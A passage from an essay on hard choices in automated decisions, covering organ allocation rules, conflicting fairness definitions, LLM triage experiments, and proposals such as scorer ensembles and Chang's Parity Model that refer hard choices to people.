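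A predictor needs different training data to tell these patients apart. Most surveys make people answer yes or no. Researchers could let them say that neither option seems better, then use a small-improvement test to rule out ties. For example, they could slightly raise the chance of surviving CPR and ask again.

There is some evidence that a model could learn which choices a person finds hard. In one part of *Who Gets the Kidney?*, people could remain undecided. A small neural network trained on each person's own answers still predicted 76% of them correctly, compared with 82% when everyone had to choose. "Undecided" could mean several things besides a hard choice, but the result suggests that a person's indecision follows a pattern.

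If the prediction is that the man would probably have found the choice hard, his wife can no longer rely on substituted judgment to decide. On Chang's theory, he would have had to commit himself to one of the options, and a prediction that he would have done so is not itself a commitment. His wife may find this a relief, because she has been trying to work out what he would have chosen and dreading getting it wrong. She could now decide on other grounds, such as his comfort or what their children can accept.

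The same report could do harm if doctors read it as permission to follow the hospital's default. It could also be mistaken, because a model with very little information about a patient will produce probabilities close to even, which look the same as those for a patient who would have been torn. If the man had firmly decided against CPR and told only a friend, labeling the choice hard could lead his doctors to ignore the friend. A predictor should therefore label a choice hard only when it has evidence of the man's own indecision, such as his answers to earlier questions, and should otherwise report that there isn't enough evidence to tell.

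## Choices that apply to many people: fairness rules, organ allocation and triage

A wife deciding about CPR for her husband is deciding for one patient, but governments and hospitals also have to decide for thousands of people they will never meet, such as those waiting for a liver. They usually adopt a rule in advance, which a computer can then apply to each case without anyone having to weigh the values again.

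### From single cases to rules

Suppose two patients could use the same available liver. One has an urgency score of 35 and is 400 miles away. The other is less ill, with a score of 30, but is only 50 miles away. (These figures are invented.) The sicker patient needs the liver more, but a long journey costs money and the liver deteriorates on the way. A surgeon who had to choose might find neither option better.

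Wang describes a simple rule that would decide who receives a donated organ. It ranks every candidate in the country by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor's hospital.

| Penalty per 100 miles | Sicker patient | Nearer patient | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 35 − 4 = 31 | 30 − 0.5 = 29.5 | The sicker patient |
| 2 points | 35 − 8 = 27 | 30 − 1 = 29 | The nearer patient |

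The answer changes at a penalty of about 1.4 points. Once someone sets the penalty, the rule determines the answer in this case and every later one. The hard choice is now how large the penalty should be, rather than which of the two patients to choose. Wang calls this a second-order question.

The penalty works like the weight in the formula for surgery and monitoring. The man with prostate cancer could use his own weight, as McDougall's value-flexible system would allow, but patients on a waiting list can't each have their own penalty, because each would pick the one that got them the liver. The same rule has to apply to all of them, including those who think it is wrong.

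Deciding in advance has advantages. Similar patients get similar treatment, and the people who set the rules don't know whose lives depend on them. They can also compare rules by their results over a year. But the choice between two rules can still be hard in the strict sense. Suppose one rule would prevent 20 deaths a year and another would halve the differences between regions. A health minister may find neither better, even if the first rule would prevent 21 deaths instead of 20.

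### Three definitions of fairness

Researchers have worked out exactly one conflict between fairness rules for scores that estimate a person's risk of something, such as a disease or a future arrest. In a 2016 investigation, Julia Angwin and colleagues argued that COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, was biased against Black defendants because it overestimated their risk more often than that of white defendants. Others answered that its estimates were equally reliable for both groups.

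Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain how both sides could be right. They define three conditions, which I give here for a disease:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, the share of people with a given score who have the disease matches the score. If 100 men and 100 women score 30%, about 30 of each have it.
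- Balance for the negative class: people who don't have the disease get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do have it get the same average score in both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the disease is equally common in both groups. An example with two groups of 1,000 people can illustrate the proof, where 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second have the disease.

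1. If the score is calibrated, the scores in each group add up to the number of people who have the disease, so they total 500 in the first group and 200 in the second.
2. Let x be the average score of healthy people and y the average score of ill people. The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups.
3. In the first group, 500x + 500y = 500, so x + y = 1.
4. In the second group, 800x + 200y = 200, so 4x + y = 1.
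5. Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1. Every healthy person then scores 0% and every ill person scores 100%, which is perfect prediction.

The same conflict arises with tests that give only a yes or a no. Suppose that in both groups, a test finds 80% of the people who have the disease, and 80% of its positive results are correct.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 500 | 200 |
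| Correct positive results | 400 | 160 |
| False positive results | 100 | 40 |
| Healthy people | 500 | 800 |
| Share of healthy people with a false positive | 20% | 5% |

A healthy person in the first group is four times as likely to get a false alarm. In both groups, one in five positive results is wrong. But the disease is more common in the first group, so there are more positive results, and the false ones are spread over fewer healthy people.

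This test doesn't meet the full calibration condition, which also covers negative results. In the first group, 100 of the 500 people who test negative are ill, compared with 40 of 800 in the second. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, Chouldechova and Corbett-Davies's group showed at about the same time that the conflict arises for yes-or-no tests even if only positive results have to be equally reliable in both groups.

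Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to perfect or the disease is almost equally common in both groups. This holds however the score is produced, so a hospital can't avoid the conflict by replacing its software with a committee of doctors. Even a score that meets all three conditions may not be useful. If the disease is equally common in both groups, a hospital could meet them by giving every patient the same score, but that wouldn't help doctors identify who is ill.

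### Does it follow that no definition is better?

Goodman uses this conflict to support his claim about the hiring program. He cites a survey that lists more than twenty definitions of algorithmic fairness. Some people think fairness means applying the same rules to everyone, while others care more about people's outcomes. Since the definitions conflict, Goodman concludes that some of them are on a par, and that people have to commit to one before a machine can apply it.

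He describes the two balance conditions slightly wrongly, as applying to the candidates a program recommends or rejects. In Kleinberg and colleagues' paper, they apply to people grouped by whether they are actually good candidates, so an excellent candidate whom the program rejects still belongs in the positive class. The mistake doesn't affect his main argument, which depends only on the conflict between the definitions.

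The bigger problem is the step from "we can't meet them all" to "none is better". Here are two ways to give healthy people in both groups the same chance of a false alarm (the figures for the stricter cut-off are invented):

| | False positives, first group | Ill people missed, first group | False positives, second group | Ill people missed, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 100 (20%) | 100 | 40 (5%) | 40 |
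| More false alarms in the second group | 100 (20%) | 100 | 160 (20%) | 40 |
| Stricter cut-off in the first group | 25 (5%) | 200 | 40 (5%) | 40 |

The second row equalises the false alarms by giving them to 120 more healthy people, which benefits nobody. It satisfies a fairness condition that the original test violates, but almost everyone would think it is worse overall. So two rules can satisfy conflicting definitions of fairness without being on a par.

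The third row is much harder to compare with the first, because it has 75 fewer false alarms but 100 more missed cases. Which is better may depend on what the test is for. If a positive result leads to another blood test, a false alarm is a nuisance and a missed case could be fatal, so the original test seems better. If a risk score is used to decide whether to hold someone in jail, false alarms matter far more. There may be no answer to which definition is better in general, even though the answer is clear for each use.

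Kleinberg and colleagues say they aren't recommending a definition of fairness. But when they discuss COMPAS, they call it "clearly crucial" that a risk tool be calibrated, and say only that it may still be important to know that the tool violates the other two conditions. They seem to rank calibration above those conditions, at least for that use.

Goodman also relies on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who called some concepts "essentially contested" because people can keep disagreeing about how to use them, with respectable arguments on each side. But lasting disagreement isn't evidence of parity, since each side may think its own definition is clearly better. Goodman grants that some answers are plainly wrong, such as giving all the jobs to men, so he needs a reason to think that the remaining ones can't be ranked.

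The small-improvement test could show that a choice between fairness rules is hard. A doctor might find neither the original test nor the stricter cut-off better for her clinic, and still find neither better after the manufacturer improves the stricter version so that it misses 195 ill people in the first group instead of 200. Some choices between fairness rules are probably like this, and Goodman may be right about his hiring program. But he would have to show it for that program specifically, and the mathematics isn't enough to show it.

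### Simulating the distribution of livers

Organ allocation makes these trade-offs easier to see because researchers can estimate what each rule would do. They use discrete-event simulation, which *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* calls a standard tool for this purpose. The program simulates a series of events, such as patients joining the waiting list, getting sicker or dying. When an organ arrives, the program offers it to patients in the order set by the rule, then updates the list. Researchers can test many rules on the same patients and organs without risking anyone's life.

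Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, the companion website to a paper on American liver transplants, list the results of such a study. According to Wang's account, they used historical registry data to simulate hundreds of versions of seven distribution schemes. The rule with a penalty for distance is one example. For each version they recorded:

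- deaths, including deaths on the waiting list and after a transplant;
- how far the livers travelled, how long it took and what share went by air;
- how sick patients typically were when they got a transplant, and how much this varied between regions.

The last item measures geographic fairness. If patients in one region have to become much sicker than patients elsewhere before they get a liver, where they live affects their chance of survival.

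Bertsimas and colleagues then plotted the results as trade-off curves, which show the Pareto front of allocation rules. Four invented rules illustrate how to read one:

| Rule | Deaths a year | Regional variation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10 |
| B | 1,010 | 6 |
| C | 1,020 | 7 |
| D | 1,060 | 2 |

Policymakers can drop rule C, since B is better on both counts. Moving from A to B loses 10 lives and reduces regional variation by 4 points. Moving from B to D reduces it by another 4 points but loses 50 lives. A minister who didn't know this might have chosen D because it is the fairest. The curve shows how many lives are lost for each gain in fairness, but it doesn't determine how much fairness is worth. Bertsimas and colleagues left that decision to the policy community.

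The researchers had already made some value judgements by choosing what to plot, although this division of labour seems sensible. *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* (Akshat, Gentry and Raghavan, 2022) measures geographic fairness differently, by the ratio of available livers to patients at each transplant centre. When every donor hospital shares livers within the same radius of 500 nautical miles, that ratio ranges from 0.37 to 0.84. Akshat and colleagues let the radius vary by hospital to make the lowest ratio as high as possible, and narrowed the range to 0.55–0.60.

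That is a large improvement by their measure, but the two measures can give different results. Two regions might each have six livers for every ten patients, while the patients in one are much sicker. The ratios would be equal, but patients in the two regions would still be at different stages of illness when they got a liver. A policymaker who sees only one of the curves may not realize that another measure could have been used.

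### Disputes about the score

The United States ranks adults who need a liver largely by a score called MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which uses blood tests to estimate how soon a patient will die without a transplant. Lin (2025), in *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation*, objects that putting urgency first saves lives but can reduce the total time patients live after transplant. In an invented case, one patient will probably die within three months and would live five years with a new liver. Another can wait a year and would live fifteen years with one. MELD ranks the first patient higher because it does not count the extra ten years.

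Maximising only years of life would have the opposite fault, since it could leave the sickest patients to die. Lin therefore proposes maximising the expected benefit of a transplant within two limits. The rule would use a predicted difference between patients only if the prediction was reliable enough, and it would never pass over someone at high risk of dying for a small or uncertain gain. Lin compared this rule with MELD in simulations based on registry data.

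The limits are a reasonable way to protect the sickest patients, but someone still has to decide what counts as a high risk and a small gain. Lin varied the harm threshold and the required level of confidence to see how much they mattered. The test is useful, but it doesn't settle which threshold to use, and the choice of weights had the same problem.

The dispute over how far livers should travel has lasted longer, and Akshat and colleagues designed their circles partly to answer legal challenges to earlier rules. A later rule, Acuity Circles, shares livers more widely so that very sick patients further away have a better chance. Researchers quoted by Medical Xpress (2023) argue that this may not be the best way to balance fairness and efficiency, and would instead equalise the ratio of donors to waiting patients across regions. Their model also predicts how a new rule changes the chance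 that a patient will accept an offered organ. A simulation can go wrong if it assumes that people will behave as they did under the old rule.

If a treatment moves a patient up the transplant list, doctors have a reason to choose it. In 2018, the United States gave higher priority for heart transplants to patients on short-term mechanical support for the heart. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* notes that hospitals have used such support more since then, and some much more than others, so the change may have made access less equal between regions. Some of the patients given this support may have needed it anyway.

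Since 2018, the United States has also been switching the allocation of all organs to continuous distribution, a system that combines urgency, expected benefit, distance and other factors in a single score. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes a tool that lets policymakers explore the trade-offs as they design the new rules. Such a policy already applies to lungs, and in simulations it reduced deaths on the waiting list by about 20%.

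A single score can't represent a hard choice, but that matters less here than it did for the man with cancer, who wanted to know which treatment was better for him. A transplant system has to give a donated liver to somebody within hours. Those who run it can honestly say who comes first under the rule, as long as nobody tells the patient in second place that her life was worth less. When the score's weights are public, people can also dispute them, which they couldn't do if each surgeon decided privately.

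### Teaching a model one doctor's priorities

Allocation rules have weights that people can read. A hospital might instead give a language model some of its past decisions and use it to infer the priorities. Isaac Kohane tried this with triage, the process of deciding which patients to see first.

*Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) starts with a doctor who has one free half-hour tomorrow. She can see either a 58-year-old man with osteoporosis and high cholesterol or a 72-year-old man with poorly controlled diabetes. Doctors often disagree about cases like this because they weigh urgency, benefit and cost differently.

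Kohane had GPT-4o write 1,800 short descriptions of patients and drew 200 pairs at random. Kohane, a physician, alone decided which patient in each pair to see first. Three models from 2024 then judged the same pairs, three times each. In a second round, the models saw his decisions on 100 other pairs before making their own. The table gives their agreement with him as kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

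| | GPT-4o | Gemini Advanced | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, no examples | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Easy pairs, no examples | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Hard pairs, no examples | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| All pairs, after 100 examples | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The models scored only between 0.22 and 0.34 on the straightforward cases, although Harvard Medical School's article about the experiment describes them as doing well on these. On the hard pairs, they agreed with Kohane only slightly more often than chance would predict. This might be because neither patient in a pair had the stronger claim and he had to pick one, or because the models missed something that he noticed.

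The examples helped GPT-4o and made the other two models worse. Kohane then told the models to go by the number of quality-adjusted life-years each patient would gain. Their agreement with him fell almost to zero, which is unsurprising, since waiting one more day rarely shortens anyone's life by much. But with this rule, GPT-4o gave the same answers every time.

This had an odd effect on the index that Kohane had devised to measure how well a model responds to such training:

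index = change in agreement with the doctor + λ × change in the model's agreement with itself

Kohane set λ (lambda) to 1, so that both changes counted equally. GPT-4o's agreement with him had fallen by 0.08 and its agreement with itself had risen by 1.14, which gave it an index of about 1.1, the highest in the study. A hospital that cared only about whether the model followed its doctors would set λ to 0 and get a negative score. Kohane acknowledges that other values of λ could be defended. So somebody has to choose a weight even when measuring how well a model follows someone's values.

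In another of Kohane's tests, one patient in each pair clearly belonged to a sicker group, and Claude agreed with him on all 20 pairs. When he changed the standard so that anyone with eye pain came first, Claude's agreement dropped to 0.31 and stayed there after it had seen 81 example decisions. This matters for any hospital that changes its policy. With a written rule, the hospital could change one line and know that the change had worked.

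The models also applied the same principle in different ways. When Kohane asked them to explain their choices, all three said they had favoured the worst-off patient. One pair was a 43-year-old with breast cancer and a 71-year-old with Alzheimer's disease. GPT-4o and Claude put the cancer patient first, citing the urgency of cancer, while Gemini put the Alzheimer's patient first, citing his age. These explanations came after the decisions and may not describe how the models reached them. Still, helping the worst-off first isn't precise enough to be a rule.

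All three models are now out of date, and Kohane warned that his sample was too small to rank them. The 12 models later tested on the 50 medical dilemmas were much more consistent. Kohane's question about whose decisions a model should learn remains open, because he doesn't think there is one correct standard for triage.

### The Human Values Project

Kohane (2025), in *The Human Values Project*, proposes collecting decisions from many more people through an international effort centred on a large study, the Clinical Decision Dynamics Study. The study would record what people decide and what they think they ought to decide in many clinical situations, and would include patients and the public as well as professionals. Harvard Medical School's article mentions plans to test models in rural India and in Chinese and American cities, and to see whether developers can adjust them to local values.

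By 2026, Kohane and his colleagues had published early work that included the triage experiment, the study of 50 dilemmas and the proposal for value labels on AI tools. The results come from few people and mostly from one country, so they can't yet show how much priorities differ around the world.

A hospital could learn from the data that its model puts younger patients first far more often than local people would. But people's preferences alone can't settle what the rule should be. If most people in a region would put women last, for instance, a fair rule would ignore that preference. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* also suggests that public preferences may not be enough, and describes the ethicist Robert Veatch's proposal to rank requirements of justice above total benefit.

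A rule that suits most people can also fail someone with unusual needs. In a talk reported by Mount Sinai, Kohane suggested developing personal models that account for the individual patient and could flag cases the general model doesn't fit. This could help, but making an exception for one patient on a waiting list means moving another down.

### Are these choices political?

Chang's theory is about one person who faces a hard choice and commits to an option. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) apply it to groups in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that when a system affects many people with different interests and unequal power, its hard choices are political, and developers should not make them on everyone else's behalf.

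They also argue that such choices come up at every stage of building a system. Their four stages fit liver allocation well, although the examples are mine:

| Stage | The dilemma | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the system is for | Including enough people, but still reaching a decision | Do patients who never got onto the waiting list have a say? |
| Choosing what it represents | Leaving facts out, or representing them badly | Should the score include expected survival? |
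| Optimising it | Meeting the specification, or working well in practice | Will hospitals accept the offers that the simulation assumed? |
| Putting it to use | Letting people leave, or giving them a voice | How can a patient object to her place on the list? |

Dobbe and colleagues want people to have ways to object at each stage, and developers to treat an objection as a sign that the design may need to change. An ethics committee that approved a project at the start would miss most of these decisions. For example, the change in the use of heart support became visible only after the new rule took effect.

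Some of Dobbe and colleagues' advice is hard to apply to organ allocation. They want to keep open the option of not building a system if people can't agree. That makes sense for facial recognition, but donated livers still have to be allocated, and without a rule the decision would fall to whoever is on duty. Most patients also can't go elsewhere, so the right to object matters more.

A political conflict also needn't involve a hard choice. A region with plenty of livers may oppose a new rule because the region would lose some of them, even if the rule is clearly better for the country. Dobbe and colleagues move quickly from people's disagreement to the idea that the options are on a par. Goodman's argument about fairness has the same gap.

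A public procedure can settle a rule legitimately without showing that it is the best one. Suppose a transplant authority publishes the trade-off curves, hears objections, votes and sets a date to review the result. Someone who wanted a different rule can accept the decision because of how the authority made it, and still think it wrong. If the choice was hard, there was no best rule to find, so a legitimate procedure was the most anyone could ask for. Otherwise, the authority may have legitimately chosen the worse rule, and its critics should be free to keep saying so.

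Dobbe and colleagues could accept much of this. They want a "legitimate consensus" and quote the view that social problems are never solved for good and have to be settled again and again. The danger is that engineers later inherit the weights and treat them as facts about what is best. *Ethics-by-design* (2022) offers a framework that combines ethical theory, data and the views of the people affected, and uses organ allocation as its case study. If the authority also records who objected and why, the next review can start from those objections.

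The procedure itself can affect the outcome. Suppose three equally large groups rank three allocation rules like this:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Sickest first | Longest survival | Equal regions |
| Second choice | Longest survival | Equal regions | Sickest first |
| Third choice | Equal regions | Sickest first | Longest survival |

Two of the three groups prefer "sickest first" to "longest survival", two prefer "longest survival" to "equal regions", and two prefer "equal regions" to "sickest first". If the authority votes on two rules and then puts the winner against the third, the third rule always wins. Whoever decides the order of the votes can therefore choose the result, much as an engineer can by setting a weight. The authority could avoid this by drawing the order at random, or by agreeing on another voting method before anyone knows which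 rule it would favour.

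## How a system could recognise a hard choice, and who then settles it

A transplant authority can argue over two allocation rules because its members can see the disagreement. A program that applies a single formula always produces a winner or a tie, so its output never shows any disagreement. Wang calls this the identification problem. He distinguishes it from the resolution problem, which would remain even if a program could recognise hard choices. The program could pick an option at random, but it couldn't come to prefer one by thinking the choice over.

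### Why an even split isn't enough

Engineers already have a measure of how undecided a system is. If the system gives two options the probabilities p and q, its entropy is

entropy = −(p × log₂ p) − (q × log₂ q)

The entropy is 1 if both options have a probability of 50%, about 0.47 if the split is 90% to 10%, and 0 if the system always picks the same option. A high value does not necessarily mark a hard choice.

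But as Wang argues, missing information or a tie can also produce an even split, so the entropy can be 1 in all three cases. Slightly improving one option would reveal a tie, but missing information and a hard choice could still look the same.

Low entropy doesn't show that a choice is easy, either. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) found that most language models of the time were uncertain about morally ambiguous scenarios, while a few large commercial ones shared clear preferences. The scenarios were the same for every model, so the difference must have come from the models.

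Entropy also leaves out how strong the reasons on each side are. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which someone has to decide what a runaway trolley will hit. If the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, there is hardly any reason to spare either, and Flanigan and Si call this indifference. If it is between the person's mother and 1,000 strangers, there are powerful reasons on both sides, which they call conflict. A standard model for learning from people's choices, Bradley–Terry, can't tell the two apart because it uses only the difference between two scores:

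probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The penalty formula for the man with prostate cancer has the same defect. At a weight of 2.8, surgery's advantage on metastases is worth about 13 points, and so is monitoring's advantage on leakage. The formula subtracts one from the other and gets roughly zero, as it would for two identical surgeons. A system that kept both numbers could distinguish the two cases. Those numbers still wouldn't establish that the man's choice was hard, because strong reasons can also balance exactly.

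### A panel of scorers

Wang's own proposal is an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs a program combines. Ensembles usually take a vote to make their predictions more accurate, but Wang's would require unanimity. It contains several scorers, each with its own precise weights that represent one permissible way to trade the objectives off. He takes the idea from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare the permissible rankings in a person's mind to the members of a jury.

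If every scorer puts the same option first, that option is better. If every scorer gives the options the same score, they are equal. If the scorers disagree, the choice is hard. Here is the result for the cancer patient with weights of 2, 3 and 4, using the trial's figures and then an invented operation that lowers leakage from 24% to 23%:

| Weight | Surgery (24% leakage) | Surgery (23% leakage) | Monitoring | Lower penalty |
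|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2 | 33.4 | 32.4 | 29.8 | Monitoring |
| w = 3 | 38.1 | 37.1 | 39.2 | Surgery |
| w = 4 | 42.8 | 41.8 | 48.6 | Surgery |

The scorers disagree about whether the original operation is better than monitoring. They all rate the new operation above the original, but they still disagree about whether it is better than monitoring. If the original operation and monitoring had been equal, the improvement would have put surgery ahead on every row, so they weren't equal. The panel reproduces the small-improvement test, which no single scorer could do.

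A bigger improvement does settle the choice. A scorer with weight w rates surgery higher if the percentage of men with leakage is below 11 + 4.7w, which is 20.4% for a weight of 2 and 29.8% for a weight of 4. The panel therefore recommends surgery below 20.4%, recommends monitoring above 29.8%, and calls the choice hard in between.

The system ignores the two-to-one majority for surgery because adding a fourth scorer with a weight of 2.5 would make it two against two. Unanimity is more stable because the gap between the two penalties grows or shrinks steadily as the weight changes, so if the scorers at 2 and 4 agree, every scorer between them agrees as well.

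The panel is worse at recognising ties. Two treatments have the same penalty at all three weights only if they have the same rates of metastases and leakage. Wang is right that the scorers will all call identical options equal, but people can also be indifferent between options that differ. If a patient had one exact weight of about 2.8, surgery and monitoring would be equal for him, but the panel would wrongly call his choice hard.

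The scorers could also all make the same mistake. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022), point out that differences in value often don't match differences in the facts. A second car is less useful than the first, and a machine with one part missing may be worthless. Each scorer treats every percentage point of leakage as equally bad. A man might care much more about going from a 1% risk to none than from 24% to 23%, and no choice of weights would capture that. A more varied panel could include scorers with different formulas as well as different weights.

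Wang presents the ensemble as a concept and hasn't tested whether it is technically feasible. He expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single scorer. For two treatments and two outcomes, the extra time and expense are trivial, but a self-driving car would have to run the whole ensemble many times a second.

### Who decides which weights are permissible

Wang imagines experts who agree that several sets of weights are permissible, but he doesn't give a procedure for choosing those sets. That choice can matter as much as choosing a single weight did. If the lowest weight is 3 instead of 2, all the scorers favour surgery and the panel recommends it.

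Too wide a range is also a problem. Almost anyone would take the invented treatment that cuts metastases from 9.4% to 1% and raises pad use from 11% to 11.1%. But a scorer with a weight of 0.01 would still rate monitoring higher, and that one disagreement would be enough for the panel to classify the choice as hard. A company that wanted its system to act without interruption would have a reason to set a narrow range, while one that feared blame might set a very wide one.

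For a decision about one patient's own body, his judgements can set the range. If metastases and leakage were all that mattered to him, a doctor could vary the leakage figure and ask which treatment he thought better:

1. At 24% he finds neither better, so his range must include weights both above and below 2.8.
2. At 20% he still finds neither better, so the range must extend below about 1.9.
3. At 15% he would have the operation, so all his weights must be above about 0.9.

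The man gave the first two answers in the small-improvement test. They show that the panel with weights of 2, 3 and 4 is wrong about him, because it would recommend the refined operation with 20% leakage. His lowest weight is between 0.9 and 1.9, and a few more questions would narrow it down. Asking about operations with more leakage would find his highest weight in the same way.

A transplant authority can't do this because its patients disagree. It could publish a range after hearing objections and treat a rule as clearly better only if it came out ahead across that range.

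Wherever the limits come from, the panel makes them look sharper than they are. When the lowest weight on the panel is 2, it calls the choice hard if 20.5% of men leak but recommends surgery if 20.3% do. Nobody can judge so finely that a difference of two men in a thousand should change the answer. Adding more scorers doesn't help, because one of them always has the lowest weight. It would be more honest to show the man the tipping point, so he could see that the operation only just qualified as better.

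### Missing facts inside the panel

So far the panel has taken the medical facts as known. ProtecT's data are consistent with surgery cutting the rate of metastases by anything from about 24% to 71%, and the panel's verdict depends on where in that range the truth lies:

| Reduction in metastases | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 4 | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring is better |
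| 50% | Monitoring | Surgery | Surgery | Hard choice |
| 71% | Surgery | Surgery | Surgery | Surgery is better |

For a man whose weights run from 2 to 4, this choice is hard on the best estimate, but a larger trial might make it easy. A system should therefore vary the facts and the weights separately. If the panel's verdict depends on the facts, he may do well to wait for another scan. If the panel stays split under every plausible set of facts, waiting for better evidence won't help him choose.

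Wang contrasts his ensemble with robust optimisation, a set of methods for making decisions that hold up when some numbers are uncertain. Robust optimisation assumes that a correct set of weights exists but nobody is sure what it is, while the ensemble assumes that no correct set exists, even when nothing is uncertain.

Weights of 2, 3 and 4 could be three ways of weighing the outcomes that the man would accept, or three guesses at the one weight he has, and the arithmetic can be the same either way. A split means that his choice is hard in the first case, but only that the system needs to know more about him in the second. An epistemicist would say that it is always the second. So the panel can't show by itself that a choice is hard. It calculates what follows from a judgement that people made when they set the range, which is useful because people are bad at such calculations in their heads.

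### Learning the label from people

Developers might prefer to train a language model on choices people have already labelled as hard. Wang doubts this would work in practice. Wang considers adding "incommensurable" to surveys as an answer alongside "equally good", but objects that people would need careful conceptual training to use it properly.

Laitinen and Sahlgren think the amount of data a system would need is a further obstacle. A list of people's heights is enough to work out who is taller than whom, but separate facts about A and B don't determine whether A loves B. They think parity is more like love, and that a system would need to learn it pair by pair, which means 4,950 pairs for 100 options. They conclude that if Chang is right about parity, it is bad news for robots.

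The panel suggests that the problem is less serious than it seemed. It stores three scores for each treatment and no information about pairs, yet it ranks the improved operation above the original and leaves both unranked against monitoring. With 100 treatments it would need 300 scores. This reproduces the pattern that worried Laitinen and Sahlgren, although it doesn't show that the unranked pairs are on a par rather than incomparable.

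Flanigan and Si offer some evidence that people's indecision is worth recording. In their simulations, a program learned simulated people's priorities by asking them to compare options, one pair at a time. When undecided people had to choose anyway, and did so at random or by some bias, the program was much less accurate on some measures and slightly less accurate on others. It needed considerably fewer questions when people could report indecision. Even a general "I can't decide" helped, though it didn't distinguish conflict from indifference.

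If a man says he would choose surgery when leakage is 24%, a program can infer that he prefers surgery at that rate, but not how strongly. If he says he can't decide, it can infer that 24% is close to the point where his choice would change. These were simulated people, though, and real people may say they can't decide because they are tired of the questions.

Real people may also be undecided because the question leaves out information they need. Someone who wants two regions to get a fair share of livers can't say who should get this liver without knowing where the others went. Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable and prove that asking about single cases can completely fail to reveal the strongest of them. They suggest asking people to state their priorities directly and using those answers to interpret their choices.

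A language model's own indecision would be a poor substitute for data about people. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of moral violations, such as harming someone physically or betraying one's group, and asked which was worse. They presented six sets of cases, which differed in severity, in two orders each, for a total of 60 tests across the five models. They checked whether a model's choices fitted any ranking of the principles.

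The choices mostly followed a single ranking in 36 of the 60 tests, but they followed it at least 90% of the time in only eight. Another of their checks, which is directly relevant to Wang's panel, allowed a model to draw its answers from several rankings, as a person with conflicting values might. In any one ranking of A, B and C, at most two of the statements "A is worse than B", "B is worse than C" and "C is worse than A" can be true. The probabilities of the three therefore can't add up to more than 200%, even across a mix of rankings, so a model that affirmed each of them 90% of the time would fail. Only 13 of the 60 tests passed this check.

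Changing which violation came first altered the ranking, or the way the choices departed from it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. A model's answers may therefore suggest a conflict between two values when they partly reflect the order in which the values were presented. Wasson and colleagues took each answer from the model's first word or part of a word, before it could reason, and models that reason first might do better. The experiment also doesn't rule out that a model could predict which choices *people* find hard. But a developer who built a model to do this should at least test it with the options in both orders.

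Even an accurate labeller would predict how people usually respond, and Wang notes that this is very different from working out how the options compare. The difference matters to a patient who knows he couldn't live with an untreated cancer, even if most men would find it hard to choose between surgery and monitoring.

### The Parity Model

In *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter published in 2024, Ruth Chang proposes that designers make decision-making machines useful and safe by having them recognise hard choices and turn to a person when one comes up. She doesn't want to ban machines from making decisions for people. She argues that a ban would be impossible to enforce and is too late, since algorithms have decided for years who gets a mortgage.

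People can already be "in the loop" in other ways. A soldier may have to start a weapon, or may be able to stop it, and an engineer may supply the weights in a formula. In Chang's version, whether a person is brought in depends on how the options compare. In a passage that Wang quotes, Chang writes that in a hard choice "a machine should halt its processing and await human input".

The proposal changes the system's inputs as well as its outputs. Michael Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises a talk Chang gave in February 2025 on what she considers two mistakes in AI design. One is to replace a value with something measurable that isn't itself a value. For example, a hiring program may look for applicants whose CVs resemble those of current staff, and mark people down for belonging to a different group. Chang thinks no such stand-in tracks a value across a wide range of circumstances.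 She wants specialised systems that work mostly with evaluative facts, each built for a distinct kind of value problem.

The other mistake is to assume that one option must be better or the two must be equal. Her alternative, the Parity Model, adds "on a par" as a fourth verdict. If the system reaches that verdict, it hands the choice to a person instead of picking an option.

It isn't obvious how a machine would learn evaluative facts. For the man with cancer, one such fact might be how badly leakage would disrupt the life he wants, and a stand-in for it might be what similar men chose. But a program can learn that fact only from his answers, his records or other people's judgements, all of which can mislead in the ways that the standard gamble and time trade-off did. Chang is right that a hiring program shouldn't treat resemblance as merit, but a system that asked people about merit would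 still depend on their answers.

Chang and Nick Hawes, who directs the Oxford Robotics Institute, lead a project to build the model. It was one of 20 projects to win British government seed grants of up to £200,000, according to the institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes it as a one-year project using simplified "toy" models. In the faculty's recruitment example, the system flags a hard choice between two candidates, and the hiring committee clarifies which values matter most. The committee's answer settles the case and changes the algorithm for later ones.

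The team is also prototyping an app for personal decisions. The user describes a choice, and the app identifies whether it is hard, goes through the values at stake, and then tries to elicit a commitment that would resolve it. The team doesn't appear to have published any results from the app or the toy models, so outsiders can't judge how well either detects parity.

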